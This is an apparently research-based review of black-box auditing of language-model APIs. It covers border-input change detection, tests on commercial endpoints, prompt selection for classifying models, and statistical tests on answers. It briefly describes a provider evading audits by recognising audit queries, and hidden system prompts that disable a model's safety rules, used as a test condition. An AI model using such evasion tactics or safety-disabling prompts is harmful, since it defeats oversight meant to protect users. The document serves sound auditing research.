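The auditor misses a change only if every answer on both sides is a token that both versions can give. Let $p_1$ be the share of the reference version's possible tokens that the suspect version can also give, and $p_2$ the share of the suspect version's tokens that the reference version can also give. The probability of a miss is then at most

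$$p_1^{\,n_1}\, p_2^{\,n_2}$$

Suppose two tokens are tied in the reference version, and a small change makes one of them win every time. Then $p_1$ is 1/2 and $p_2$ is 1, so the probability of a miss after 50 reference answers is at most $2^{-50}$, less than one in a quadrillion. The number of new answers does not affect this bound, but it largely determines the false-alarm rate. If the model has not changed, three new answers to one prompt will all be the same token, causing a false alarm, with probability $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 1/4$.

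Six new answers would lower the false-alarm rate to 3%. Prompts with three tied tokens need more answers, because three answers include all three tokens only 22% of the time. The auditor would need 11 to get the rate below 5%.

A better way of comparing the answers would not help much either. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove that, when one of two tied tokens wins, no test on $n$ answers from each version can have two error rates that sum to less than $2^{-(n+1)}$. Their own test comes within a constant factor of this limit. To do much better, the auditor has to collect more answers, from the same prompt or from others.

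Adding prompts reduces false alarms only if the auditor combines the results sensibly. In the researchers' pseudocode, a mismatch on any one prompt counts as a change. With five prompts and three new answers to each, this rule would give a false alarm $1-0.75^5 = 76\%$ of the time. In their experiments, the researchers instead averaged the total variation distance between the new and reference answers across the five prompts.

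If the reference answers are split evenly, this distance is 0.5 when the three new answers agree and 1/6 when they don't. The average then depends only on how many of the five prompts got three identical answers. The table shows the effect of different thresholds in this simplified case.

| Prompts with three identical answers needed to report a change | False-alarm rate | Power if the change breaks three of the five ties | Power if it breaks all five |
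|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 44% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 6% | 100% |

Five prompts with three answers each can thus give a reliable result, even though each prompt is unreliable alone, provided that the change breaks most of the ties. The average distance also works better on uneven prompts. When the reference answers are split 90–10, an unchanged model gives three identical answers 73% of the time, and the support test would report a change each time. The total variation distance in these cases is usually only 0.1, because the three answers are nearly always the common token, so these prompts hardly raise the average.

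### Detecting very small changes on TinyChange

To measure how small a change B3IT can detect, the researchers needed models that differed from the original by known amounts. They used *TinyChange*, a benchmark that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had created for log-probability tracking because they knew of no existing benchmark that varied the size of a change systematically. It takes an open model and makes altered copies of it, with the size of the alteration going up in powers of two. For B3IT, the researchers used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and extended the range of alterations:

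- Fine-tuning, either of the full model or with LoRA, for 1 to 4,096 steps on one conversation each.
- Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, chosen either at random or by size. The share ranges from about one in a million to all of them.
- Random noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation from about one billionth to 1.

The fine-tuning data are real conversations between users and GPT-4. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues chose them because the models had probably already learned from similar text, so training on them should change the models only subtly. They also mixed their queries with simulated traffic to reproduce the variation that a busy server causes.

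B3IT reached its AUC of 0.90 with five prompts and three new answers to each. Hourly checks would take 131,400 queries a year and cost about $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, the next-best black-box method, a version of Gao and colleagues' test run at temperature zero, had an AUC of 0.61. It reached 0.88 at $67 a year, about 30 times B3IT's cost. Log-probability tracking did slightly better than B3IT, but it needs grey-box access.

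B3IT detected a single step of full fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that in a small Qwen model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and that it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as one full step. All the methods they tested, including log-probability tracking, had trouble detecting LoRA changes.

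Ten answers to each of five border inputs work better than 50 answers to one, partly because the prompts are more varied. Also, six answers are enough to show with reasonable confidence that the model is no longer undecided, so most of the 50 answers to a single prompt add little.

The comparison with other black-box methods is convincing because all of them were tested on the same altered models. The AUC of 0.90 is harder to interpret for a real update because it is an average that depends on which changes were tested. These included obvious changes, such as setting every weight to zero, and noise so slight that rounding would erase it from most weights.

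The AUC also does not show how many false alarms an auditor would get. Hourly monitoring involves 8,760 checks a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms for each endpoint. An auditor who checks that often needs to set a very strict threshold or wait until several checks give the same result.

### Tests on commercial services

The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 OpenRouter endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, because open models on their own machines could be easier to audit than commercial services. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints after 1,000 prompts, and on 76% after 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included endpoints that answer only after some reasoning. They found five or more border inputs, enough for the standard test, on 69%.

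To keep costs down, the researchers left out endpoints whose input and output prices averaged more than $0.50 per million tokens. They also left out free endpoints and those that added many tokens to a one-letter prompt. The 78% therefore applies to cheap models, and the share could be higher or lower among the most expensive ones.

The researchers monitored a different set of endpoints they had chosen before this survey. They searched 93 endpoints, found border inputs on some, and monitored 53 for 23 days. Each day they collected three new answers to each border input and compared them with the 50 reference answers. At these endpoints' average prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.52 a year for each endpoint. The initial search and reference answers cost less than half a cent.

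A change counted only if the average total variation distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. In theory, the distance reaches 0.5 when a model that was evenly split between two tokens now always outputs one of them. The four-day requirement excludes chance results, but also any fault that the provider fixes sooner.

Eight endpoints changed by this standard. The clearest case was at Together AI, which redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, according to its public changelog for 29 January 2026. The replacement has about twice as many parameters, and users who had not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name. The case confirms that B3IT can detect a change on a live service, but such a large substitution is a weak test of its sensitivity.

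Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI's changelog lists a redirect of the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 six days before the Mistral redirect, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues suggest that the other two companies may have made a similar swap. There is no direct evidence that they did, since the changelog covers only Together AI's service. The remaining changes have no public explanation.

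Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days is a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found 0.86 per year with log-probability tracking. The two studies used different endpoints and counted changes differently, and with only eight changes, the true rate for the B3IT endpoints could plausibly be between about 1 and 5 per year. At either study's rate, someone who relies on an endpoint for a year should not assume that it will stay the same.

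### Hidden reasoning and the first token

B3IT works only if the auditor can see the first token the model produces. Some models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the provider may hide it. For this reason, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could not test two of the 131 endpoints, both of which served OpenAI's open gpt-oss models through Amazon Bedrock. The visible answer is a poor substitute because it depends on all the hidden tokens before it and can vary even if no tie exists at its first token.

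When the API returns the reasoning, the auditor can use its first word instead. This costs more, because some endpoints return nothing unless the auditor pays for hundreds of reasoning tokens. But the auditor could then look for changes anywhere in the reasoning at no extra cost.

Providers can also set a minimum answer length that users may request. On 24 September 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had started rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. If every B3IT query returned 16 tokens, hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $26 a year instead of $2.20.

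Some models nearly always start their answers with the same token. OLMo 2 gave the same first token in response to every prompt in the TinyChange experiments, so the researchers used the second token instead. Some changes to a model affect only later tokens. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues think such changes are rare, because most changes to a model affect weights that also influence the first token.

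### Odd behaviour at temperature zero

The theory describes what happens as the temperature approaches zero, while B3IT usually runs at exactly zero, and the two cases differ more than expected. The researchers counted how many requests it took to find a border input as they lowered the temperature. The counts approached a limit, but the count at exactly zero did not match it. They suspect that many providers' software treats temperature zero as a special case, though Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, still calls the jump a mystery.

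If the software picks the highest-scoring token at temperature zero, the variation in a border input's answers comes from the server rather than from random sampling. The split between the two tokens can then depend on how busy the server is. Suppose a prompt gets "Yes" when the batch is small and "No" when it is large. An auditor who collects all 50 reference answers at a busy time and checks again at night could see the answers change completely, even though the provider has changed nothing. Collecting the reference answers over several days would make this less likely, because the sample would cover different levels of traffic.

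A change of hardware can have the same effect. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how language models choose numbers, compared the same models on two machines with different hardware, software and number formats. At low temperatures, the results matched exactly in most cases and differed almost completely in a few, where the top two candidates were nearly tied. B3IT deliberately selects prompts that produce such near-ties, so moving an unchanged model to new hardware could break many of them at once while leaving most ordinary answers the same.

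### Why each endpoint needs its own prompts

Border inputs hardly transfer between different models, and they transfer only weakly between providers serving the same model, where the odds ratio is 2.4. If 2% of short prompts are border inputs at one provider, a border input at another provider serving the same model has only about a 5% chance of being one at the first.

An auditor therefore can't use border inputs found on a developer's official API to check a reseller. Even if the reseller served the right model, it would give only one answer to most of these prompts, and the auditor would mistake this for a change in the model. B3IT can compare an endpoint only with its own earlier behavior, so Fang and colleagues left it out of their tests on resellers.

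Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, raise the related objection that an auditor using B3IT must find custom prompts for each endpoint and may have to find new ones after every change. Their system, Stability Monitor, uses the same prompts for every endpoint. It converts the first token of each answer into an embedding, measures how far the embeddings have moved since an earlier check, and accumulates evidence over successive checks.

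In controlled tests, Stability Monitor detected changes in model, version, serving software and precision at the next check, and gave no false alarms. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. B3IT would miss a change in the provider's default temperature, because the auditor sets the temperature in every query.

Fixed prompts are convenient, but each check takes 800 requests, compared with 15 for B3IT. After a change, B3IT needs a new search and new reference answers, which together cost less than half a cent on the cheap endpoints that the researchers monitored. There is no direct comparison of the two systems' sensitivity, and most of the changes in the tests of Stability Monitor were much larger than the smallest ones in TinyChange.

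### What an alarm means

A broken tie does not show what has changed or whether users will notice. In December 2025, for example, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. B3IT could raise the same sort of alarm for a swap to a worse model, a harmless software update or a new system prompt, and its output would not distinguish between them. The average distance is little help, because a very small change can break a tie as completely as a large one.

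Leshin and colleagues also found that some endpoints are too unstable for a detected change to mean much. When they monitored Moonshot's model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct in November 2025, they detected a new change in DeepInfra's endpoint at almost every check, but none in Moonshot's own endpoint.

B3IT can also miss a serious fault that affects only a few requests. In the early weeks of Claude Sonnet 4's routing fault, for example, 15 independent queries would have had an 11% chance of including any misrouted request, and a single unusual answer would barely have changed the average distance. Even in the worst hour, only about two of the 15 answers would have come from the wrong servers. Border inputs are good at revealing a tiny change to every answer, but they offer no special advantage when a fault affects only a small share of answers, even if it changes those answers greatly.

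A dishonest provider could try to recognise an auditor's requests, send them to the old model and serve the new one to everyone else. An auditor who finds border inputs by random search can keep them secret, but hourly one-token prompts with one-token answers do not look like ordinary use. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues discuss this kind of evasion for log-probability tracking. They argue that it could create inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update.

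They recommend using frequent, cheap checks to decide when to run a fuller and more expensive set of tests.

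## Choosing a set of prompts from the answers of known models

B3IT is for finding changes of any kind, but sometimes the auditor wants to detect a particular change, such as fine-tuning on sensitive data or a biased system prompt. If the auditor can collect some models with this change and some without it, they can compare the models' answers to find which prompts distinguish the two groups. The auditor then needs to send only those prompts to the suspect version, and can reuse them in many later audits.

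Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) formalize this idea in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*. An auditor has models with known labels, such as "fine-tuned on political questions" and "not fine-tuned on them", and wants to label another model. A prompt is a *signal query* if its answers carry information about the difference being tested, and an *orthogonal query* if they carry none.

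### Sorting prompts with the discriminative factorization

For a prompt $q$ and two models $f$ and $f'$, let $d^2(q; f, f')$ be the squared distance between the embeddings of their answers. The *discriminative factorization* writes this distance as a sum over $r$ directions in which the models can differ:

$$d^2(q; f, f') = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \alpha_\ell(q)\,\phi_\ell(f, f')$$

Here $\alpha_\ell(q)$, which depends only on the prompt, is how strongly the prompt brings out direction $\ell$, and $\phi_\ell(f,f')$, which depends only on the models, is how far apart the two models are in that direction. An orthogonal query has $\alpha_\ell(q) = 0$ in every direction. A sum of this form always exists, because each prompt could have its own direction, so the method is useful only if a few directions are enough.

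The auditor estimates the directions from pilot answers:

1. Send every candidate prompt to every labelled model and compute embeddings of the answers.
2. Build a matrix with one row per prompt and one column per pair of models. Each entry is the squared distance between the pair's answers to that prompt.
3. Compute the *singular value decomposition* of the matrix. This writes it as a sum of patterns, each with a weight for every prompt, a weight for every pair, and an overall size called the singular value.
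4. List the singular values from largest to smallest and find the steepest drop, measured as the ratio of one value to the next. The number of values before the drop is the estimate of $r$, the *rank*.
5. Read off each prompt's weight in the patterns that remain, ignoring its sign. This is the prompt's *loading*.
6. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to the loadings. Prompts under the curve nearer zero count as orthogonal, and the others as signal queries.

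If $r$ is more than 1, the decomposition alone does not identify the separate directions, so the auditor also has to rotate the patterns to make each prompt load on as few of them as possible.

A small example has three prompts and three models, A, B and C:

| Prompt | Distance A–B | Distance A–C | Distance B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

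The second row is half the first and the third is zero, so a single pattern accounts for the whole matrix and $r$ is 1. The loadings are 0.89, 0.45 and 0. Model C differs from the others, most clearly on prompt 1.

None of these steps uses the labels. A prompt gets a high loading if the models answer it differently for any reason, even one unrelated to the change under test. An auditor could guard against this by dividing the average distance between models with different labels by the average distance between models with the same label, much as PromptLA divides by the reference version's own variation.

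### How many prompts the theory asks for

Suppose the auditor draws $m$ prompts at random, and a share $\rho$ of the available prompts carries no information about a given direction. All $m$ prompts miss that direction with probability $\rho^m$. With $r$ directions, the probability of missing at least one is at most $r$ times as large, if $\rho$ is the share for the direction that is hardest to hit. Helm and colleagues use this to bound the probability that the auditor can do no better than guess:

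$$P(\text{no better than guessing}) \le r\rho^m + \gamma(n)$$

The term $\gamma(n)$ accounts for the risk of having too few labelled models. It shrinks to zero as the number of labelled models $n$ grows, at a rate that depends on the models.

To keep the total probability of failure below $\delta$, the auditor can allow half of it for each term. The number of prompts is then

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\delta/2r)}{\ln \rho} \right\rceil$$

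where the brackets mean rounding up. If 70% of prompts are uninformative and $\delta$ is 5%, this gives 11 prompts for one direction and 15 for five, provided there are enough labelled models. The share of uninformative prompts matters much more than the number of directions. If it rises to 90%, the auditor needs 36 prompts for one direction and 51 for five. Selection helps by lowering this share.

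More prompts cannot make up for too few labelled models. In one simulation, each model's label depended on its combination of ten yes/no traits, with 1,024 combinations possible. With 100 labelled models, the simulated auditor's probability of doing no better than guessing stayed near one half however many prompts it used.

The guarantee is also modest, because even a classifier with a 49% error rate does better than guessing. If the embedding never maps different answers to the same point, the same bound applies to the more useful goal of getting close to the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. In both cases, the bound is for the best possible classifier, which an auditor may not find.

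### Three tests on real models

Helm and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. For each, they wrote or collected 100 prompts that should reveal the difference and 100 that should not:

- **Fine-tuning data.** They fine-tuned 100 copies of a small Qwen model, each on 500 questions and answers from the website Yahoo Answers. For half of the copies, between 10% and 100% of the examples came from the site's politics section. The signal queries were political questions, and the orthogonal queries were trivia on unrelated subjects.
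- **System prompts.** They gave a Mistral model 100 different personas, such as a cookery expert for busy professionals. Half of the system prompts included a sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches. The signal queries asked for advice in neutral terms. The orthogonal queries asked for facts, such as the square root of 144.
- **Access to documents.** They set up 120 versions of a customer-support chatbot that looks up documents from a fictional company before it answers. Sixty could see only public documents, while the others could also see restricted papers on finance, on personnel, or on both. The signal queries asked about restricted matters and the orthogonal queries about public ones.

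The method then sorted each set of 200 prompts into a selected group and a rejected group, without being told which kind each prompt was. The researchers drew prompts from each group and from the whole set, trained a classifier on 80 models and tested it on the remaining models.

In all three tasks, and for every number of prompts, selected prompts gave the fewest errors or tied for the fewest, followed by prompts drawn uniformly from the whole set and then by rejected prompts. The difference was largest for the chatbots, where the error rate was close to zero with ten selected prompts but still above 10% with about 20 rejected ones.

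The sorting only roughly matched the split the researchers had designed. They measured the agreement with the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and averages 0 if they agree only by chance. The index was 0.172 for fine-tuning, 0.182 for system prompts and 0.149 for document access, which is weak agreement but too strong to be due to chance. For two equal halves, an index of 0.17 means that about 71% of the prompts are on the expected side.

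Some of the mismatches may be faults in the design rather than the method, since nobody can be sure in advance that a prompt carries no information. But in all three tasks, the designed signal queries worked better than the selected ones, so the method did not recover all of the researchers' useful knowledge of the subject. An auditor who knows what change to look for should use that knowledge as well as the method.

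Rejected prompts still did better than chance, as did the prompts designed to be orthogonal. Helm and colleagues suggest this may happen because, for example, a model fine-tuned on politics answers a question about sport slightly differently if its fine-tuning data covered betting laws. Most prompts had a loading above zero, so dividing them cleanly into informative and uninformative is an idealisation.

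This makes $\rho$ hard to estimate. For the chatbots, the estimate ranged from 0.37 to 0.69 depending on how the researchers measured the distance between answers. With one direction and a 5% chance of failure, the formula would give four prompts at the lower value and ten at the higher. Neither number would ensure a reliable verdict on a harder task. When the researchers repeated the system-prompt task on a smaller Mistral model, ten of the designed signal queries gave an accuracy of only 75% with their usual classifier, and 100 gave 96%.

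The choice of embedding model also matters. On the system-prompt task, sorting with one of the four embedding models tested was no better than chance, and sorting with another was barely better than chance.

The estimated rank was 1 in every experiment, even for the chatbots, which the researchers had designed to differ in two ways. They attribute this to questions about finance and personnel both loading on one dominant direction. The method may also tend to produce a rank of 1, because the matrix contains only distances, which are never negative. Such a matrix tends to have one large singular value that mostly reflects the average distance for each prompt. The rank estimate worked well in simulations, but the simulated matrices had exactly $r$ patterns and no noise.

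Underestimating the rank can lead the auditor to choose a poor set of prompts. If the auditor treats all signal queries as interchangeable, the few in the final test might all be about finance. Those queries would not reveal that a chatbot has access to the personnel files if those are the only files it can access.

### Why the best prompts can make a poor set

Two prompts can each be excellent but redundant together because they give the same information. The table shows four models' answers to four yes/no questions. Each model always gives the same answer to a given question.

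| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | no | no |
| C | no | no | no | yes |
| D | no | no | no | no |

Of the six pairs of models, questions 1 and 2 each separate four, while questions 3 and 4 each separate three. An auditor who ranks the questions one by one would choose questions 1 and 2. But the answers to these two questions are identical, so question 2 adds nothing, and the auditor still can't tell A from B or C from D.

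*Greedy selection* avoids this by judging each question on what it adds to those already chosen. A common measure is *information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty about which model is answering. Telling four equally likely models apart takes two bits of information. Question 1 supplies one bit, after which question 2 supplies none and questions 3 and 4 supply half a bit each. The auditor therefore adds question 3 and then question 4, and the three questions together identify every model.

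A *decision tree* does better by choosing each question based on the previous answer. If the answer to question 1 is "yes", only A and B remain, and question 3 separates them. If it is "no", the auditor asks question 4. Identifying any model then takes two queries instead of three. However, if a model answers at random, its first answer can send the auditor down the wrong branch.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, applied this approach to image classifiers, which always give the same label to the same picture. They took 35 published classifiers and made 1,046 variants by pruning, fine-tuning, compressing the input images and other changes, for a total of 1,081 models. Their goal was fingerprinting, so they usually wanted to recognise a classifier's family despite such changes. To test whether a black-box model belongs to a given family, the auditor scores each unused picture $x$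 by

$$s(x) = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\frac{F(x,y)}{F}$$

$R(x,y)$ is the number of remaining models outside the family that give the picture $x$ the label $y$, and $F(x,y)$ is the number inside the family that do. $F$ is the total number of models left in the family. The score is the number of models outside the family that the auditor can expect to remain after the answer if the hypothesis is right. The auditor sends the picture with the lowest score, discards every model whose label differs from the answer, and repeats.

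When the model was one of the 1,081, this took at most three queries and usually one. Identifying a model's family without a starting hypothesis took at most five. When the classifier returned only its top label, fewer than 0.4% of the pictures would let an auditor settle a hypothesis about a family in a single query, so an auditor who picked at random would seldom find one.

Greedy selection does not always find the shortest sequence, but here it can't have been far off. When it used two queries, one would not have been enough, because the algorithm would have found any single picture that was sufficient.

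Richardeau and colleagues (2024), in *The 20 Questions Game to Distinguish Large Language Models*, used yes/no questions to decide whether two language models are the same. Random questions from existing benchmarks gave nearly 100% accuracy within 20 questions. With two rules for choosing questions, the researchers could distinguish 22 models with about half as many questions. Giving each of the 22 models a different set of answers takes at least five questions, because four allow only 16 combinations.

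It is not surprising that random questions did so well, since two models that agree on 80% of questions will give identical answers to 20 random ones only 1.2% of the time. This probability decays exponentially with the number of questions, as in the bound of Helm and colleagues, with the share of questions on which the models agree in place of $\rho$. But two versions that agree on 99% of questions would give identical answers to 20 random ones 82% of the time, so choosing the questions well matters much more in that case.

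### Selecting prompts when answers vary

Since a language model's answers vary, the auditor can keep a running score for each candidate instead of eliminating any on a single answer. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, did this with 94 language models and 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a smell". Each model's profile records how often it gave each word. The score of a candidate model is

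$$\sum \ln \frac{\text{times the model gave this answer} + 0.1}{\text{answers in its profile} + 0.1\,V}$$

summed over the new answers, where $V$ is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave to that question. The added 0.1 keeps an unseen answer from ruling a model out. If one model gave a word in all eight of its recorded answers and another never did, hearing that word makes the first model 81 times as likely relative to the second, rather than infinitely so.

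Parikh chose questions greedily, each time adding the one that most raised the probability given to the correct model. He chose the questions using half of each model's answers, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Each question counts as asked twice.

| Number of questions | Accuracy with random questions | Accuracy with greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.8% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 67.5% | 81.1% |
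| 15 | 80.6% | 90.7% |
| 20 | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| 25 | 92.7% | 97.1% |

Ten selected questions were about as good as 15 random ones, so selection needed a third fewer queries at that accuracy. Its advantage shrank as the sets grew, because a large random set is likely to include enough good questions.

The two halves of the data led to quite different sets. Only four of the first ten questions appeared in both, those asking for a bird, a dessert, a landmark and a reptile. Two random sets of ten from the 66 questions would share one or two on average. Parikh explains that many questions carry similar information, so small chance differences in the sample decide which of them are chosen. Both sets still had an accuracy close to 81%. An auditor should therefore not infer much from which questions were chosen, but can replace some of them with others that work about as well, which makes the audit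 harder for a provider to recognise.

Greedy selection, which Pasquini and colleagues used to choose the hand-written queries for the tool LLMmap, can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, tried to overcome this with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. The program built a set by adding one prompt at a time from 50 written by a Llama model. Once it finished a set, the researchers trained LLMmap's classifier on the answers to those prompts. The program's reward depended on the classifier's accuracy, with a penalty for using more prompts than necessary.

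After about 7,000 attempts, the program chose three prompts. In a final test on nine small open models, with 20 trials for each, the model was identified correctly in 93.89% of trials with these prompts, compared with 82.22% with three random prompts. That is 21 more correct identifications out of 180, and eight of the 21 were of SmolLM2.

This shows that choosing prompts helps, but not that reinforcement learning is needed to choose them. Kurian and colleagues compared their set with random choice and not with greedy selection, which would need only 147 training runs to pick three prompts from 50. Even trying all 19,600 possible sets of three would take less than three times as many attempts as the program made. The auditor also has to retrain the program whenever they add new models or new types of prompt. Reinforcement learning would make more sense for larger sets, where trying every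 combination is impossible.

### When the change is not in the collection

All these methods choose prompts that separate the models the auditor already has. The suspect version might have changed in a way that none of those models did, and a prompt's sensitivity depends on the direction of the change. Suppose an auditor of the company chatbots had examples of leaks from the finance files but none from the personnel files. These methods would select questions about finance, reject many about personnel, and probably clear a chatbot that could read everyone's salary. The bound does not cover this case, because it assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the labelled ones.

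*FBI* shows how much worse an auditor does without knowing the exact change. When the collection included all the variants of a classifier, the auditor needed only two ordinary pictures to tell the original from its variants. This failed only on variants with a pruned last layer, for five of the 35 classifiers. The sensitive samples of He et al., which are computed from the weights, did worse on the same classifiers. Even with 20 samples, the auditor mistook nearly every variant with reduced precision or compressed input images for the original.

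Elimination fails when the variant is unknown, because the suspect's answers may not exactly match those of any model in the collection. A single new mistake would make the auditor discard the right family. Maho and colleagues therefore used 100 or more pictures to measure how strongly the suspect's successes and failures depended on the original classifier's.

They also stopped searching for the best pictures and instead drew them at random from a pool that excluded the least useful ones. Each variant has its own ideal set, so pictures that are ideal for the known variants may be poor for the one actually in use. The pool left out very easy pictures, which every classifier gets right, and very hard ones, where the answers become almost random and even closely related classifiers disagree.

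With 100 queries and a 5% rate of wrongly claiming unrelated models, the auditor recognised 79.4% of variants when the pictures came from the whole collection. Drawing 30% of the pictures from those the original classifier gets right and 70% from those it gets wrong raised this to 91.1%. Drawing from the pictures on which the known models disagreed most gave the best result, 95.2%. Without selection, the auditor recognised only 91.5% with 200 queries.

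This is the best evidence here that prompts chosen using known models can also work on unknown variants. But the unknown variants came from the same kinds of modification as the known ones, and the task was to recognise a family, not to detect a change. Choosing prompts on which the known models generally disagree probably works better on new variants than choosing prompts that reveal one particular difference, because it doesn't assume that the next change will resemble the last.

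A set of prompts that identifies language models well can also miss changes in them. Parikh put all 96 questions to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, four times each. For 92 endpoints, the closest match among the known models was the one they were supposed to serve. But when he compared each endpoint with others serving the same model, 22 gave significantly different answers, and 18 of those were among the 92. The differences in those 18 were too small to change the closest match.

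The method can also misidentify a model after a change that the collection doesn't cover. For one endpoint advertised as Kimi K2.5, it named the predecessor, Kimi K2. When Parikh turned off K2.5's reasoning at other providers, the method also identified it as K2 wherever he could score it. The endpoint may therefore have been serving the right model in a setting for which the collection had no profile. Parikh has not tested whether the method can recognise that a model is unlike any in the collection, and he expects selected questions to have a smaller advantage on new models.

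If the reference version's weights are public, the auditor can make the missing examples by quantising, fine-tuning or pruning the model. For a closed model, the auditor can usually vary only the system prompt and the settings, as Helm and colleagues did with their 100 personas.

Either way, the auditor can test how well the selected prompts detect new kinds of change by leaving one kind out of the collection, selecting prompts using the rest, and checking whether those prompts reveal the omitted kind. Some of the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues compared with PromptLA failed a similar test.

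An auditor worried about an unforeseen change should also reserve some queries for varied prompts that were not involved in the selection. If 30% of ordinary prompts would reveal such a change, a set of five would fail to reveal it 17% of the time, and a set of ten would fail 3% of the time.

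## How many queries a reliable verdict takes

Once the auditor has chosen the prompts, the number of queries needed for a verdict depends on how the test uses the answers. Some tests use a whole passage of text and others use a single token. The number also depends on whether the auditor sends a few prompts many times or many prompts a few times, and whether they stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

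### How much of each answer a test uses

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses whole answers. Two answers count as similar to the extent that they have the same token in the same position, a measure based on the Hamming distance (the number of positions where two strings differ). The auditor compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and computes the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

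$$\text{MMD} = \bar{s}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \bar{s}_{\text{sus,sus}} - 2\,\bar{s}_{\text{ref,sus}}$$

The three terms are the average similarity between two reference answers, between two suspect answers, and between one answer from each version. If the versions are the same, the statistic averages zero. For one-token answers, it averages $\sum_y (P_{\text{ref}}(y)-P_{\text{sus}}(y))^2$, which is 0.08 if the reference version outputs "yes" 70% of the time and the suspect version 50%, and both output "no" otherwise.

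The auditor can use a *permutation test* to judge whether a value is unusually large. They pool the answers, split them randomly into two groups, recompute the statistic and repeat this many times. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that give at least the observed value. If the auditor reports a change whenever the p-value is below 5%, the false-alarm rate is 5%.

Comparing answers position by position misses some changes. Suppose the reference version answers "red red" half the time and "blue blue" the other half, while the suspect version splits evenly between "red blue" and "blue red". Under both versions, red and blue are equally common in each position, so the MMD averages zero even though the versions never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because, in most of their experiments, tests that can in principle detect any difference needed many more answers.

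The experiment used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a short Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. Each version gave an average of ten answers per prompt, up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1. With these 250 queries per version, the median power was 77.4%, but it varied widely with the model and the change. The table also includes watermarking, which biases the model's word choice so that the provider can later recognise the text.

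| Model | Power, watermarking | Power, 4-bit quantisation | Power, 8-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The prompts mattered as much as the model. In one comparison, the test detected 8-bit quantisation every time with French or Spanish passages, 79% of the time with a mixture of all five languages, and only 11% of the time with English passages. These differences would be hard to predict from reading the passages, which is a good reason to compare prompts with pilot queries.

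APIs often return plain text instead of tokens, so the auditor may have to compare characters. Comparing characters reduced the test's power to detect 8-bit quantisation of Llama 3 8B from 79% to 30%, and raising the power to 96% took about 50 answers per prompt. Swapping in a different model was much easier to detect. Even when comparing characters, the test detected every swap with 250 queries unless both models belonged to the Llama family.

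If the reference version's weights are public, the auditor can get more from each query. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use a local copy of the reference version both to generate answers and to score them:

1. Send each of 100 prompts once to the suspect version, and generate 100 answers to each with the local copy.
2. At each position in an answer, rank all possible tokens from likeliest to least likely according to the local copy, and note the rank of the token that appears. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so a higher score means more surprising words.
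3. For each prompt, compute $r$, the share of the local answers that score lower than the suspect version's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Check whether the 100 values of $r$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the versions are the same.

The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic. Sort the $n$ values from smallest to largest and call the $k$-th one $u_k$. If the values were perfectly evenly spaced, $u_k$ would be $(k-0.5)/n$, so the statistic adds up the squared distances from those points:

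$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

The sum grows as the values bunch together.

Zhu and colleagues considered a provider who sends some requests to a cheaper or altered model, and averaged each test's power over all shares of such requests from 0 to 100%. A useless test would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. For 4-bit quantisation of three models, their test scored 0.39 to 0.64 and MMD scored 0.21 to 0.63. For hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety rules, their test scored 0.86 to 0.90 and MMD scored 0.75 to 0.82. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantisation.

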